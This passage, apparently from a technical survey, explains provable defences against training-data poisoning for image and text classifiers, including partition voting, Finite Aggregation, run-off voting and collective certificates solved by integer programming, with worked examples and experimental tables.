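A larger subsample size s gives each model more data to learn from, which raises accuracy when there is no poisoning. But it also makes each subsample more likely to contain poison, so certified accuracy falls faster as the poisoning budget grows. The default sizes in the experiments were 30 for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. The radii in this table follow from the alteration formula, and no input can exceed them, however easy it is to classify.

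| Dataset and subsample size | n/s | Largest radius with known probabilities | Largest radius with 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, s = 30 | 2,000 | 1,370 | 1,300 |
| MNIST, s = 100 | 600 | 414 | 393 |
| CIFAR-10, s = 500 | 100 | 69 | 65 |

Very small subsamples also tend to be unbalanced. In a subsample of 30 random digits, any given digit is missing about 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on such subsamples tend to predict whichever class is most frequent. That class varies between subsamples, so the models' votes differ and the gap shrinks. To counter this, they gave the rarer classes more weight during training.

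The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-10 at much smaller budgets, because a network needs hundreds of photographs to learn anything useful about these ten classes. Jia and colleagues reduced this need with transfer learning. They used Inception-v3, a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, to turn each photograph into features, so that s = 100 was enough for the base classifiers. Certified accuracy rose significantly, but the certificate then depends on Inception-v3 not having been poisoned.

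### The certified vote is not the vote in use

The theorem applies to the ideal vote, but the defender votes with only 1,000 models. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) object that such certificates have an "inevitable failure probability". They also argue that certified robustness is meaningful only for deterministic predictions, since otherwise two runs on the same clean data might disagree. Wang and Feizi likewise describe bagging's guarantees as probabilistic.

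The ideal vote is deterministic, and chance enters only when the defender estimates it from their own random draws. Jia and colleagues prove that the probability of even one wrong radius in the whole test set is at most 0.001. The defender can lower this probability with only a small reduction in the certified radii.

That answers the objection for the radius, but the system still has to make predictions after an attack. In the case of 305 altered examples, the ideal vote could be as close as 0.5007 to 0.4993, and a simple majority of 1,000 models could easily go the other way. The abstention rule guards against this if the defender trains on the poisoned data with freshly drawn subsamples and applies the same test. The system will then, with the same confidence, either give the certified class or abstain. An attacker within the radius may still be able to force an abstention, which a mail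 program could handle by leaving the message in the inbox with a warning.

The fresh draw is important. Chen and colleagues also certified the finite vote against an attacker who can exploit which example went into which subsample. They trained 50 models on 1,200 images each from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing. Against five changes, the certificate for the ideal vote covered 6,633 of 10,000 test images, while the finite-vote certificate covered none.

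The zero arises because chance puts some images in many more subsamples than others. An image appears in one of the 50 subsamples on average, but more than 25 of the 60,000 images appear in six or more. Five well-chosen images can therefore appear in the training data of over half the models. In the ideal vote, no image has this extra influence, because every example is equally likely to enter a subsample.

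With very few models, the certificate for the finite vote can cover more inputs than the procedure of Jia and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used 20 models on two-class bank marketing records. Even a unanimous vote of 20 gives a lower bound of only about 0.43 on the label's probability, so the procedure of Jia and colleagues abstains on every input. The certificate for the finite vote covered 3,917 of 10,000 inputs at a budget of one. To get an exact certificate without the weak points, Chen and colleagues choose the subsamples by hashing, which limits how many subsamples any example can enter.

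## Getting a larger certificate from overlapping subsets and a second round of voting

DPA's certificate is pessimistic in two ways. It assumes that every poisoned example narrows the winner's lead by two votes, and Finite Aggregation reduces this assumed damage by letting the training sets overlap. DPA's certificate also does not use how the models that voted for a third class rank the two leading ones. Run-Off Election uses these rankings in a second round of voting.

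### Copying each example into several training sets

Wang, Levine and Feizi presented Finite Aggregation in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). The defender chooses k, as in DPA, and also d, the number of models that train on each example.

1. A hash splits the training data into kd small buckets. For images, the bucket number is the sum of the pixel values modulo kd.
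2. The defender copies each bucket into d of kd training sets, using a fixed list of d offsets. If the offsets are 0, 7 and 19, bucket 5 goes into training sets 5, 12 and 24. The numbering wraps around at the end, so every training set receives exactly d buckets.
3. The defender trains one base classifier on each training set, and all kd of them vote.

With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, there are 1,600 buckets of about 31 photographs. Each training set combines 32 buckets, or about 1,000 photographs, which is as much data as a DPA model gets with 50 partitions.

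In both DPA and Finite Aggregation, one poisoned example reaches a fraction 1/k of the models. Finite Aggregation uses each example to train d models instead of one, but it also has d times as many models, so a lead of the same percentage is d times as many votes. If the number of models stayed fixed, putting every example into three of DPA's partitions would cut the radius to a third.

### Adding up the damage

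The improvement comes from checking how the models that share a bucket actually voted. Suppose the attacker wants class c′ to overtake the winner c, and poisons bucket j. In the worst case, all d models trained on that bucket now vote for c′. As in DPA, a model narrows the lead by two if it used to vote for c, by one if it voted for a third class, and by nothing if it already voted for c′. The total is the bucket's damage:

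damage of bucket j = Σ (1 + [model votes c] − [model votes c′]), summed over the d models trained on bucket j

The prediction is safe against r insertions or deletions if, for every rival c′,

sum of the r largest damages ≤ n_c − n_c′ − [c′ < c]

As before, n_c is the number of votes for c, now among kd models, and the last term accounts for the tie rule. To find the radius, the defender adds up the damages for each rival, largest first, until the total exceeds the lead. The rival that requires the fewest buckets determines the radius.

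When d = 1, each bucket reaches one model, and the most harmful buckets are those whose model voted for the winner. Each does 2 units of damage, so the sum is 2r and the condition matches DPA's. When d is larger, a bucket does the maximum damage of 2d only if all its models voted for the winner. The certificate is therefore never smaller than one that assumes 2d for every bucket, and it is larger when the models that share a bucket disagree.

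Wang, Levine and Feizi illustrate this with a photograph of a cat. In a DPA ensemble of six models, three vote "cat" and the others vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which makes a 2 to 2 tie. Finite Aggregation with k = 6 and d = 2 has twelve models. If they vote in the same proportions, six choose "cat" and two choose each other class. Each bucket goes to two neighbouring models, and in this example no two neighbours both vote "cat", so one poisoned example can remove only one "cat" vote while adding two "dog" votes. "Cat" still wins, 5 to 4. If two models that voted "cat" had shared a bucket, the attacker could have forced a 4 to 4 tie with one poisoned example, as in DPA.

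### How much the overlap can gain

The formula also gives an upper limit on the improvement. Let g be the winner's lead over the rival as a share of all votes. A bucket does d(1 + g) damage on average, so the r worst buckets together do at least r times that. Leaving ties aside, the radius is therefore at most k·g/(1 + g), compared with k·g/2 for DPA.

For k = 50 and a lead of 40% of the votes, Finite Aggregation can certify at most 14 changes, while DPA certifies 10. With a lead of 80%, the limit is 22 instead of 20, and for a unanimous vote both methods give 25. Overlap can therefore enlarge the certificate only on inputs where the models disagree.

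Actual gains are smaller because the attacker picks the worst buckets, not average ones. A larger d reduces this effect. When each bucket reaches more models, their votes tend to be closer to those of the whole ensemble, so the worst buckets differ less from the average.

The certificate is also still somewhat pessimistic. If two poisoned buckets share a model, the sum counts the damage to that model twice, although the attacker can change its vote only once. Removing this double counting is hard in general. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, studied ensembles whose models each see only some of the input's features, such as certain pixels. They note that finding the best possible radius is NP-hard when these feature sets overlap, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In their experiments, overlapping feature sets did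 slightly better than random disjoint ones but often worse than well-chosen disjoint ones.

### Measured gains and the cost of training

Wang, Levine and Feizi compared their method with DPA, using the same network and training settings for both. The table includes the largest gain for each dataset. All budgets are measured by symmetric difference.

| Dataset | k | d | Models trained | Budget r | DPA | Finite Aggregation |
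|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 32 | 38,400 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 1,600 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 1,600 | 20 | 19.36% | 19.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 16 | 4,000 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 32 | 1,600 | 10 | 74.15% | 76.26% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 32 | 3,200 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% |

On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the gain almost disappears at a budget of 20, as the upper limit would suggest. Under DPA, a radius of 20 requires a lead of at least 80% of the votes, and little improvement is possible at that level of agreement.

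The traffic signs seem to be an exception. With k = 50 and a budget of 24, which is close to the maximum, certified accuracy rose from 14.27% to 17.61%. Wang, Levine and Feizi attribute this to ties. The tie rule can take one vote from the winner in the calculation, which is 2% of the votes in an ensemble of 50 models but only 0.06% in one of 1,600.

These comparisons use different sets of trained models, so chance could explain some of the differences. With small values of d, a few results were slightly worse than DPA's, such as a 0.81-point drop on GTSRB with d = 8. A cleaner test keeps the models fixed and changes only the calculation. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the finer count increased the radius for 37.92% of the test images, by an average of 1.18. On MNIST, it increased the radius for 58.01% of the images, by an average of about 18.

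Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the single models had an accuracy of 56.27%, compared with 56.15% for DPA, and the vote had an accuracy of 70.44%, compared with 70.15% for DPA.

The larger certificate requires more computation. Training 1,600 CIFAR-10 models takes about 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 75 minutes for DPA's 50. Each prediction also takes 32 times as much computation. For MNIST, the defender would have to run 38,400 networks to classify one digit. Smaller values of d require less computation but gain less. With d = 8, the improvement on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10 was under one point.

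### A bridge to random subsamples

If d grows without limit and the hash functions behave like random ones, each example enters each training set independently with probability 1/k, which is the selection scheme that Chen and colleagues certified in 2020. Finite Aggregation can therefore be seen as a finite version of random subsampling. Its certificate is exact, so a defender who uses d = 32 gets a valid radius for the vote of those models without needing a confidence level.

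Wang, Levine and Feizi also point out that certificates for random subsamples use only the winner's lead, whereas theirs uses the votes of the particular models that each example reaches. They suggest that DPA's lack of estimation error may partly explain why it tends to do better in experiments. On CIFAR-10 with ten poisoned examples, DPA certified more than 46% of the test images, while the random methods certified fewer than 40%. However, the methods cover somewhat different attackers, and the numbers come from separate studies.

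### A second round between two classes

Run-Off Election, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires no extra training because it keeps the models of a DPA ensemble and changes only how their votes determine the winner.

A neural network classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. In the first round, each model votes for its highest-scoring class, and the two classes with the most votes advance to the second round. Each model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Ties in both rounds go to the class with the smaller index.

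Models that voted for one of the finalists vote the same way again, so the second round can differ from the first only because of models that had voted for other classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd call these models "wasted" under a plain vote because they contribute essentially nothing to the certificate.

In the run-off, a model's scores only determine which class it votes for, and every model has one vote. If the defender instead averaged the scores over all the models, a single poisoned model could give one class an enormous score and decide the result alone.

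### Two ways for the attacker to win

In the proof, the lead of class a over class b is a's votes minus b's votes, minus one more if b has the smaller index. Class a ranks ahead of b exactly when its lead is at least zero. Changing one model reduces the lead by at most two, so a class with a lead of L stays ahead after up to ⌊L/2⌋ changes.

A first-round lead compares how many models have each class as their favourite. A head-to-head lead between two classes compares how many models score each above the other, even if their favourite is a third class. Let w be the winner of the run-off and f the other finalist.

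**Beating the winner in the run-off.** For the other finalist, this means overcoming w's head-to-head lead. Any other class y must do two things: overtake f in the first round to reach the final, and then beat w there. The attacker needs enough changes for both, so the harder task sets the limit. The number of changes that w survives is

R₁ = min over y ≠ w of max(⌊first-round lead of f over y / 2⌋, ⌊head-to-head lead of w over y / 2⌋)

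When y is f itself, the first term is zero and only the head-to-head lead matters.

**Pushing the winner out of the top two.** This requires two other classes to overtake w in the first round. If the attacker moves a vote from w to one of them, w's lead over that class falls by two and its lead over the other class falls by one. Let S(a, b) be the number of changes that w survives when its leads over the two classes are a and b. Then

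S(a, b) = 1 + min(S(a − 2, b − 1), S(a − 1, b − 2))

The recursion stops at zero when one more change could make both leads negative, which happens when neither lead is above 1, unless both are exactly 1. R₂ is the smallest value of S over all pairs of rivals.

The attacker will choose the route that needs fewer changes to the training set, so the certified radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂. The defender can compute the values of S once and reuse them for every input. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the certificate in this form, slightly adjusting the original stopping rule to make the radius the largest possible against an attacker who fully controls every model he reaches.

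### A message that splits 21 models

Suppose a mail program uses 21 models to sort messages into three folders: spam (class 0), newsletters (class 1) and personal (class 2). A new message gets nine votes for spam, eight for personal and four for newsletters. Each model's scores also show which folder it would choose between any two.

| Number of models | First choice | Spam or personal? | Spam or newsletters? |
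|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | spam | spam | spam |
| 4 | newsletters | spam | newsletters |
| 5 | personal | personal | spam |
| 3 | personal | personal | newsletters |
| **Result** | **spam 9, personal 8, newsletters 4** | **spam 13, personal 8** | **spam 14, newsletters 7** |

Under the plain vote, spam leads personal by one vote, so the radius is zero (half of one, rounded down). One poisoned email could make the vote 9 to 8 in favour of personal and get the message into the inbox.

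The run-off is between spam and personal. The four models that voted for newsletters assign a higher probability to spam than to personal, so spam wins by 13 to 8. With this lead of five, spam would still win if any two models changed their votes.

The attacker could also try to get newsletters into the final and make it win there. Newsletters trails personal by four votes in the first round and loses ties only to spam, so two changes are enough to tie the vote at 6 to 6 and put it in the final. But spam's head-to-head lead over newsletters is seven, which survives three changes. The contest against personal is easier for the attacker, so R₁ is 2.

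To push spam out of the top two, the attacker has to get both other classes past it. Spam's first-round leads are one over personal and five over newsletters. The quickest attack moves votes from spam to newsletters:

- after one change, the vote is 8 for spam, 8 for personal and 5 for newsletters;
- after two changes, it is 7, 8 and 6, and spam still qualifies;
- after three changes, it is 6, 8 and 7, and spam is out.

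So R₂ is also 2, and the run-off has a certified radius of 2, compared with 0 for the plain vote. Rewriting one training email adds 2 to the symmetric difference, one for the deleted original and one for the inserted replacement, so this radius covers one rewritten email.

### When the run-off does not help

With two classes, both always reach the run-off and every model votes the same way in both rounds, so the predictions and radii are exactly the same as with the plain vote. A filter that only separates spam from legitimate mail therefore gains nothing from the run-off. It could still benefit from Finite Aggregation, because models that share a bucket can disagree even with two classes.

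A third class with no votes doesn't help either, since only models that voted for it can add to the winner's lead. For the same reason, the run-off cannot raise the maximum radius, which is half the number of models.

The run-off can reduce a radius or change the prediction. If the four newsletter models in the example had split evenly between spam and personal, spam would have won the final by 11 to 10, with a radius of zero. If all four had preferred personal, personal would have won by 12 to 9. The method helps only if the models that voted for a third class tend to rank the right answer above its main rival. A model trained on little data may still do this even if its first choice is often wrong.

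### Gains from the run-off

Rezaei and colleagues tested the run-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with both DPA's and Finite Aggregation's models, and it raised certified accuracy by up to 3 to 4 percentage points. Finite Aggregation gains about as much over DPA, but the run-off on DPA's models needs no additional training. The run-off is a good first choice for a defender who has more than two classes and access to the models' scores.

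Hammoudeh and Lowd also test the voting rule, but they divide the features, instead of the training examples, among the models, so each model uses its own share of the pixels in every image. An attacker who controls one pixel in all the training images and in the image to be classified can influence only one model. The certificate counts controlled pixels, so its numbers are not comparable with DPA's, but the run-off works in the same way.

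With 180 models on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against an attacker who controls 24 pixels was 38.53% for the plain vote and 41.60% for the run-off. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned for the median radius, the run-off raised the radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

### The boosted ensemble

Rezaei and colleagues also report that applying the run-off to a boosted version of DPA gains about 12 to 27 points over the previous best methods. This comparison changes both the ensemble and the voting rule. Since the run-off gained at most 3 to 4 points on ordinary ensembles, most of the improvement probably comes from the boosting.

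Better base classifiers alone can produce gains of this size. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* kept DPA's plain vote and its network but trained the models with AutoAugment, a published set of image transformations that vary the training examples. The improved models matched the accuracy of the original ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB.

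The defender can use this saving to train more models. If twice as many partitions produce models of the same accuracy, the winner leads by about the same share of the votes but about twice as many votes, so the radius also doubles. In the experiments, the poison budget at a similar certified accuracy roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

If every image's certified budget doubled in DPA's CIFAR-10 results with 50 partitions, the share of images certified at a budget of 10 would rise by about 12 percentage points, from 46% to the 58% now certified at a budget of 5. At a budget of 20, the share would rise by about 27 points, from 19% to 46%. A voting rule that adds 3 or 4 points is a small improvement by comparison.

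The two kinds of improvement can be combined, because one affects how well the models vote and the other affects how the defender counts their votes. But if computing time is fixed, better training on small partitions looks like a better use of it than training 32 times as many models.

### Letting models abstain

A defender can also let a base classifier abstain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tried this while investigating defences based on nearest neighbours, which classify an image by the labels of the most similar training images. These defences had seemed to rival DPA because they tolerated far more poison in tests where low accuracy on clean data was acceptable.

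The experiment also tested DPA with the same kind of classifier as the nearest-neighbour defences, to see whether the voting scheme explained its lower robustness. Each base classifier compared images by the directions of their edges and took a majority vote among the training images within a fixed distance, abstaining if there were none. With these base classifiers, DPA was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences, so their advantage had come from how they compared images, not from a better way of combining votes.

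The usual allowance of two votes per poisoned example still covers the worst case when models can abstain. If poison makes an abstaining model vote for the rival, the lead shrinks by only one, as it does when a model switches to the rival from a third class.

### Voting rules since 2023

More recent certificates have often kept the plain vote. Wang and Feizi chose DPA to represent the whole family in their study of practical questions because the other methods are closely related to it. The generalized theorem in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (November 2026) is also about the class with the most votes in a single round.

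*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (April 2026) also leaves the vote unchanged. It gets a larger certificate against label flips by using white-box knowledge of the models, which neither Finite Aggregation nor the run-off uses.

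## Certifying a whole test set at once

DPA, random subsampling, Finite Aggregation and the run-off all certify one input at a time. Counting the inputs whose certified radius is at least the poison budget gives a valid lower bound on how many predictions in a test set will stay the same. This bound is often too low because it assumes the attacker can use a different poisoned dataset for each input. A collective certificate instead bounds how many predictions a single poisoned dataset can change.

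### Three emails and five partitions

Suppose a spam filter with five partitions classifies three emails, each by a vote of three to two. For email A, the winning votes come from the models trained on partitions 1, 2 and 3. For email B they come from 1, 4 and 5, and for email C from 2, 4 and 5.

The winning class for each email leads by one vote, so each email has a certified radius of 0, and pointwise counting certifies none of them against one insertion or deletion. But that single change affects only one partition, and it can change an email's prediction only if that partition's model voted for the winning class.

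| Touched partition | Email A | Email B | Email C | Predictions that can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | can change | can change | safe | 2 |
| 2 | can change | safe | can change | 2 |
| 3 | can change | safe | safe | 1 |
| 4 | safe | can change | can change | 2 |
| 5 | safe | can change | can change | 2 |

The attacker cannot change all three predictions by poisoning a single partition, so at least one stays the same. The collective certificate is therefore 1, while the pointwise count is 0. At a budget of two, the collective certificate is also 0, because an attacker who poisons partitions 1 and 4 can change all three predictions.

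With the collective certificate, the defender can promise that at least one of the three predictions will hold, but can't certify any particular email, because which predictions hold depends on the partition the attacker picks.

The more useful kind of certificate therefore depends on what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues argue that collective certificates are more practical, because most poisoning attacks studied in research aim to lower accuracy over a whole test set. But a contractor who wants a single rival bid to disappear can use his whole poisoning budget against that one email, and only the email's pointwise radius limits him.

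A collective certificate also applies only to the inputs used to compute it. Chen and colleagues suggest computing it over the batch when a system classifies many images at once, and over all the system's past predictions when inputs arrive a few at a time.

### Why the radii are not enough

The relation between the two kinds of certificate is a general one. In symbols, with D standing for a poisoned dataset within the budget,

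min over D of Σ_j [prediction j survives D] ≥ Σ_j min over D of [prediction j survives D]

The attacker must use one dataset against every input j on the left side of the inequality, but can pick a new one for each input on the right. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) gives this inequality for attacks on a trained model, where one altered image can change the labels of many pixels. It holds for poisoning for the same reason.

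Schuchardt and colleagues also point out that the left side may be no better than the right. If the defender knows only the radius of each prediction, they have to assume that an attack of size r breaks every prediction with a radius smaller than r at once.

The collective gain depends on which model cast which vote. Suppose the winning votes for all three emails had come from partitions 1, 2 and 3. The radii would still be 0, but altering partition 1 could now change all three predictions. A defender who wants the collective gain therefore has to keep each model's vote on each test input, not just the totals.

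### The attacker's choice as an integer program

For five partitions and three emails, we can check every attack by hand. For larger cases, Chen and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a binary integer linear program, in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and the goal and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Their method, from the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, was the first collective certificate for bagging in general.

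Let N be the number of training examples, G the number of models and M the number of test inputs. The main unknowns are:

- P_i, which is 1 if the attacker alters training example i;
- A_g, which is 1 if the attacker controls model g;
- Y_j, which is 1 if the prediction on test input j changes.

Slightly rearranged, the program is

maximise Y_1 + … + Y_M, subject to

1. P_1 + … + P_N ≤ r
2. A_g ≤ sum of P_i over the examples in model g's training data, for every model g
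3. Y_j can be 1 only if, for some rival class c′, Σ_g A_g · d_gj(c′) > n_c − n_c′ − [c′ < c]

The first constraint is the poison budget. The second allows the attacker to control a model only if its training data contains an altered example. The third compares the damage with the winner's lead on input j, where c is the winning class and n_c and n_c′ are the votes on clean data. The damage d_gj(c′) that model g can do on input j is 2, 1 or 0, counted as in Finite Aggregation. For email A, altering an example in partition 1 does 2 units of damage, which exceeds the lead of 1.

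Chen and colleagues convert the "only if" in the third constraint into weighted-sum form, using additional 0-or-1 unknowns and a large constant that switches a constraint off when it doesn't apply. A standard solver can then handle the program.

If an attacker can change at most M_ATK predictions, the defender can certify that at least M − M_ATK predictions stay the same. To certify accuracy, the defender includes only the inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly, and subtracts M_ATK from their number to get how many are guaranteed to stay correct.

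The program also gives an exact pointwise certificate for a single input when models have overlapping training data. If one model trains on two altered examples, A_g is still 1, so the program counts the damage to that model once, whereas Finite Aggregation's simpler sum counts it twice.

Chen and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight. The solution lists specific examples to alter, and if the attacker controlled every vote of the models trained on any of them, exactly M_ATK predictions would change. A stronger guarantee therefore requires more information than the votes and which examples each model was trained on, such as the white-box knowledge of the models used in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*.

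### Splitting the test set

Solving the program exactly is NP-hard. It is hard even with one input and a unanimous vote, where the attacker has to find r examples that together reach more than half of the models. This is a form of the maximum coverage problem, which involves choosing a few sets to cover as many items as possible.

Chen and colleagues' formal proof that their problem is hard is incomplete. They rewrite the problem as a binary integer program and note that such programs are hard to solve in general, but easy problems can be written in the same form. The link to maximum coverage, which they mention separately, supplies the missing reason.

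With disjoint partitions, DPA's formula gives the answer for a single input. Certifying many inputs together is again a coverage problem. In the email example, the attacker looks for the partition whose model voted for the winning label on the most emails.

Chen and colleagues get around the difficulty by splitting the test set into groups of a fixed size, solving the program for each group, and adding up the results. The total time then grows only linearly with the number of test inputs.

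The sum is a valid upper limit on the damage. Suppose the best attack on the whole test set changes 300 predictions, 12 of them in the first group. The program for that group computes the most predictions that any attack could change in it, which must be at least 12. The same is true of every other group, so the results add up to at least 300. They can add up to more, because the most damaging poisoned dataset may differ from group to group.

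Groups of one input give the pointwise count, and a single group containing the whole test set gives the exact answer. Splitting the three emails into a group of two and a group of one lowers the certificate from 1 to 0. Any two of the emails have a winning vote from the same partition, so neither email in the group of two can be certified, and the third cannot be certified on its own.

Another shortcut is to allow fractional unknowns, as if the attacker could touch half a partition. This gives the attacker more options than a real one has, so the bound is still valid, and the resulting linear program is much easier to solve. Schuchardt and colleagues use this method for attacks at prediction time, and so does *Collective Certified Robustness Against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, 2024). On Citeseer, a network of linked scientific papers, Lai's program took less than a minute and raised the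 share of certified predictions from 0% to 81.2% against an attacker who adds 5% more nodes to the network.

### How many models one example can reach

For plain bagging, even an exact solution of the program often certifies nothing, because a few widely sampled examples can together affect more than half of the models. An attacker who controls that many models can change every prediction, including the unanimous ones.

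A defender can delay this point by limiting how many models any example can reach. Call this limit Γ. Then r poisoned examples reach at most r·Γ models. To control more than half of the G models, the attacker needs r·Γ > G/2, which means

r > G / (2Γ)

Chen and colleagues print this bound as N/(2Γ) in both their paper and their slides, apparently misprinting the number of models as the number of training examples. In a DPA ensemble with 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, each example reaches one model, so Γ = 1 and the printed formula would mean that the attacker needs at least 25,000 examples. But 26 insertions, one in each of 26 partitions, are enough to control a majority, and the formula with G correctly puts the number above 25.

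This bound applies only to the budget at which the certificate fails for every input. A prediction with a narrow lead can change at a much smaller budget.

### Hash bagging

Hash bagging is a way of keeping Γ small for any number of models and any subsample size s.

1. The defender divides N by s and rounds down to get k, the number of disjoint partitions of about s examples that the data can fill.
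2. A hash function assigns every example to one of these k partitions, and the defender trains one model on each, as in DPA.
3. If the defender wants more than k models, a different hash function divides the same data into k new partitions for the next models. This continues until there are G models, and the last round can stop early.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six training examples and three models, each trained on a subsample of three examples. Here k is 2. The first hash function determines the training data for two of the models, and a second determines it for the third. An inserted example enters the training data of one of the first two models and may also enter that of the third.

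In general, an inserted or deleted example affects at most one model per hash function, so Γ is G/k rounded up. An altered example can affect two models per hash function. As in DPA, training must also be repeatable.

Adding hash functions does not raise the largest budget that a vote can withstand. Doubling the number of models also doubles the number that each example reaches, so G/(2Γ) stays at about k/2. On Fashion-MNIST, using models that each trained on 1% of the data, Chen and colleagues found that the number of certified predictions rose until there were 100 models, the number that one hash function can supply, and then declined slightly.

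Hash bagging at its best setting is therefore the same as DPA. The additional hash functions are for defenders who need a different combination of model count and subsample size, such as 50 models each trained on a tenth of the data. In the experiments, hash bagging was about as accurate as plain bagging, and its accuracy varied much less across sets of hash functions than plain bagging's did across random draws.

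### A much smaller search

Hash bagging also simplifies the integer program. For plain bagging, the program has to consider which of the N examples the attacker alters, which gives 2^N combinations before the budget rules any out. For hash bagging, it only has to consider which of the G models the attacker reaches, so there are 2^G combinations. A single constraint replaces the first two:

sum of A_g over the models of one hash function ≤ r, for every hash function

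Here r is a symmetric difference, so an alteration counts as two.

For CIFAR-10 and 50 models, counting combinations of partitions instead of photographs reduces the number from 2^50,000 to 2^50. With a budget of seven, the number falls from about 10^29 ways to choose seven of the 50,000 photographs to about 100 million ways to choose seven of the 50 partitions.

The new program lets the attacker choose the partitions separately for each hash function, even though every function hashes the same examples. An attacker who inserts new examples can do this by trying variants until one falls into the desired partition under every hash function. Chen and colleagues use such insertions to prove that this certificate is tight too. An attacker who can only delete is limited to the existing examples, so the true worst case may be milder.

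The defender can shrink the program further by leaving out every input that is safe pointwise, because no attack within the budget can change its prediction.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues trained 50 Network-in-Network models on CIFAR-10, each on about 1,000 photographs. With these settings, hash bagging needs only one hash function, so the models form a DPA ensemble and the collective certificate requires no new training. They certified the predictions on all 10,000 test images with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and limited its running time to two seconds per image in the program.

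At a poison budget of 15% of the number of models (seven or eight insertions or deletions), pointwise counting certified 6,067 predictions. The collective program for the whole test set certified 6,204, and splitting the test set raised this to 6,686. The table shows the same comparison at other budgets and for 100 models with about 500 photographs each.

| Budget as a share of the models | 50 models, pointwise | 50 models, whole set | 50 models, split | 100 models, pointwise | 100 models, whole set | 100 models, split |
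|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,221 | 8,393 | 8,694 | 7,685 | 7,744 | 8,137 |
| 15% | 6,067 | 6,204 | 6,686 | 4,612 | 4,618 | 5,061 |
| 25% | 4,229 | 4,290 | 4,826 | 2,593 | 2,598 | 2,987 |
| 35% | 2,635 | 2,664 | 2,995 | 1,217 | 1,221 | 1,341 |
| 45% | 978 | 1,034 | 996 | 222 | 224 | 222 |

These numbers include wrong predictions that stay the same. When only correct predictions are counted, the certificate for 50 models at a budget of 15% rose from 51.86% to 55.53% of the test images. This gain of 3.67 percentage points is about as large as the best gains from Finite Aggregation or the run-off.

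The budgets in the table are relative to the number of models, so each row allows twice as many poisoned examples for the 100-model ensemble as for the 50-model one. At the same budget of 15 insertions or deletions, splitting certified 5,061 predictions with 100 models and 4,067 with 50.

For plain bagging with 50 models, the exact collective certificate covered 3,621 predictions at a budget of 5%, compared with 2,737 for the exact pointwise certificate. Both covered none at 10% or 15%. The certificate of Jia and colleagues for the ideal vote still covered 876 predictions at 15%.

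### Why splitting certified more

Splitting the test set gave a better result here because the solver ran out of time on the whole set. An exact solution for the whole set would be at least as good as any split.

A solver that stops early returns the most damaging attack it has found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. Only the upper limit gives a valid certificate, since a worse attack than the one found may exist. With thousands of images at once, this limit was still far too high when time ran out. Splitting the images into smaller groups let the solver get much closer to the exact answer for each group. This gave a lower limit overall, even though it allows the attacker a different poisoned dataset for each group.

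More computing time would not have helped much. Without splitting, the number of certified predictions on CIFAR-10 grew roughly with the logarithm of the solving time, so each doubling added about the same small number.

The best group size depends on the attacker's budget. Chen and colleagues tested this with 50 models on random groups of images that were not safe pointwise. At a budget of 5%, groups of 75 worked best, with 17.6% of the predictions in a group certified to survive, compared with 8.2% for groups of 200. At a budget of 35%, the certified share was 0.2% for groups of 75 and 3.1% for groups of 175. When the budget is large, the attacker can break nearly every prediction in a small group, so the defender needs larger groups to gain anything.

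On two smaller tasks with two classes, the solver found the exact answer for the whole test set within 100 seconds. One task was to predict whether an electricity price would rise or fall. For this task, with 20 models and a budget of three, pointwise counting gave an upper bound of 398 changed predictions out of 10,000, but the true maximum was 274. On the bank marketing records, with the same budget, the exact solution lowered the bound only from 2,924 to 2,730. Even an exact solution can add little, depending on how the votes are distributed.

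### Where the gain disappears

With 100 models on CIFAR-10, the program for the whole test set added only six predictions to the pointwise count at a budget of 15%, and five at 25%. The time limit explains much of this small gain, since splitting the test set added 449 and 394 predictions at the same budgets.

At a budget of 45%, splitting didn't help either. It certified the same 222 predictions as pointwise counting, and the program for the whole set added two. With 50 models at this budget, splitting gained 18 predictions over pointwise counting and the whole-set program gained 56. The gains here are probably small because an attacker who can touch nearly half of the partitions has a huge number of combinations to choose from, and some of them break almost every prediction that is not safe pointwise.

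Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the program to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Most of their gains in certifying that the text stays unchanged also shrank at large budgets.

Larger gains may be possible for other kinds of classifier. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify classifiers that learn new classes from a few labelled images, using a model already trained on images and text. Their collective version assumes the attacker has one budget for all the test images, and it checks 100 of them within seven seconds. With four poisoned examples on one image dataset, it certified 94% of the answers as correct, against 37% for an earlier pointwise method. Some of that difference comes from the classifier, because the earlier method does not use text descriptions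 of the classes.

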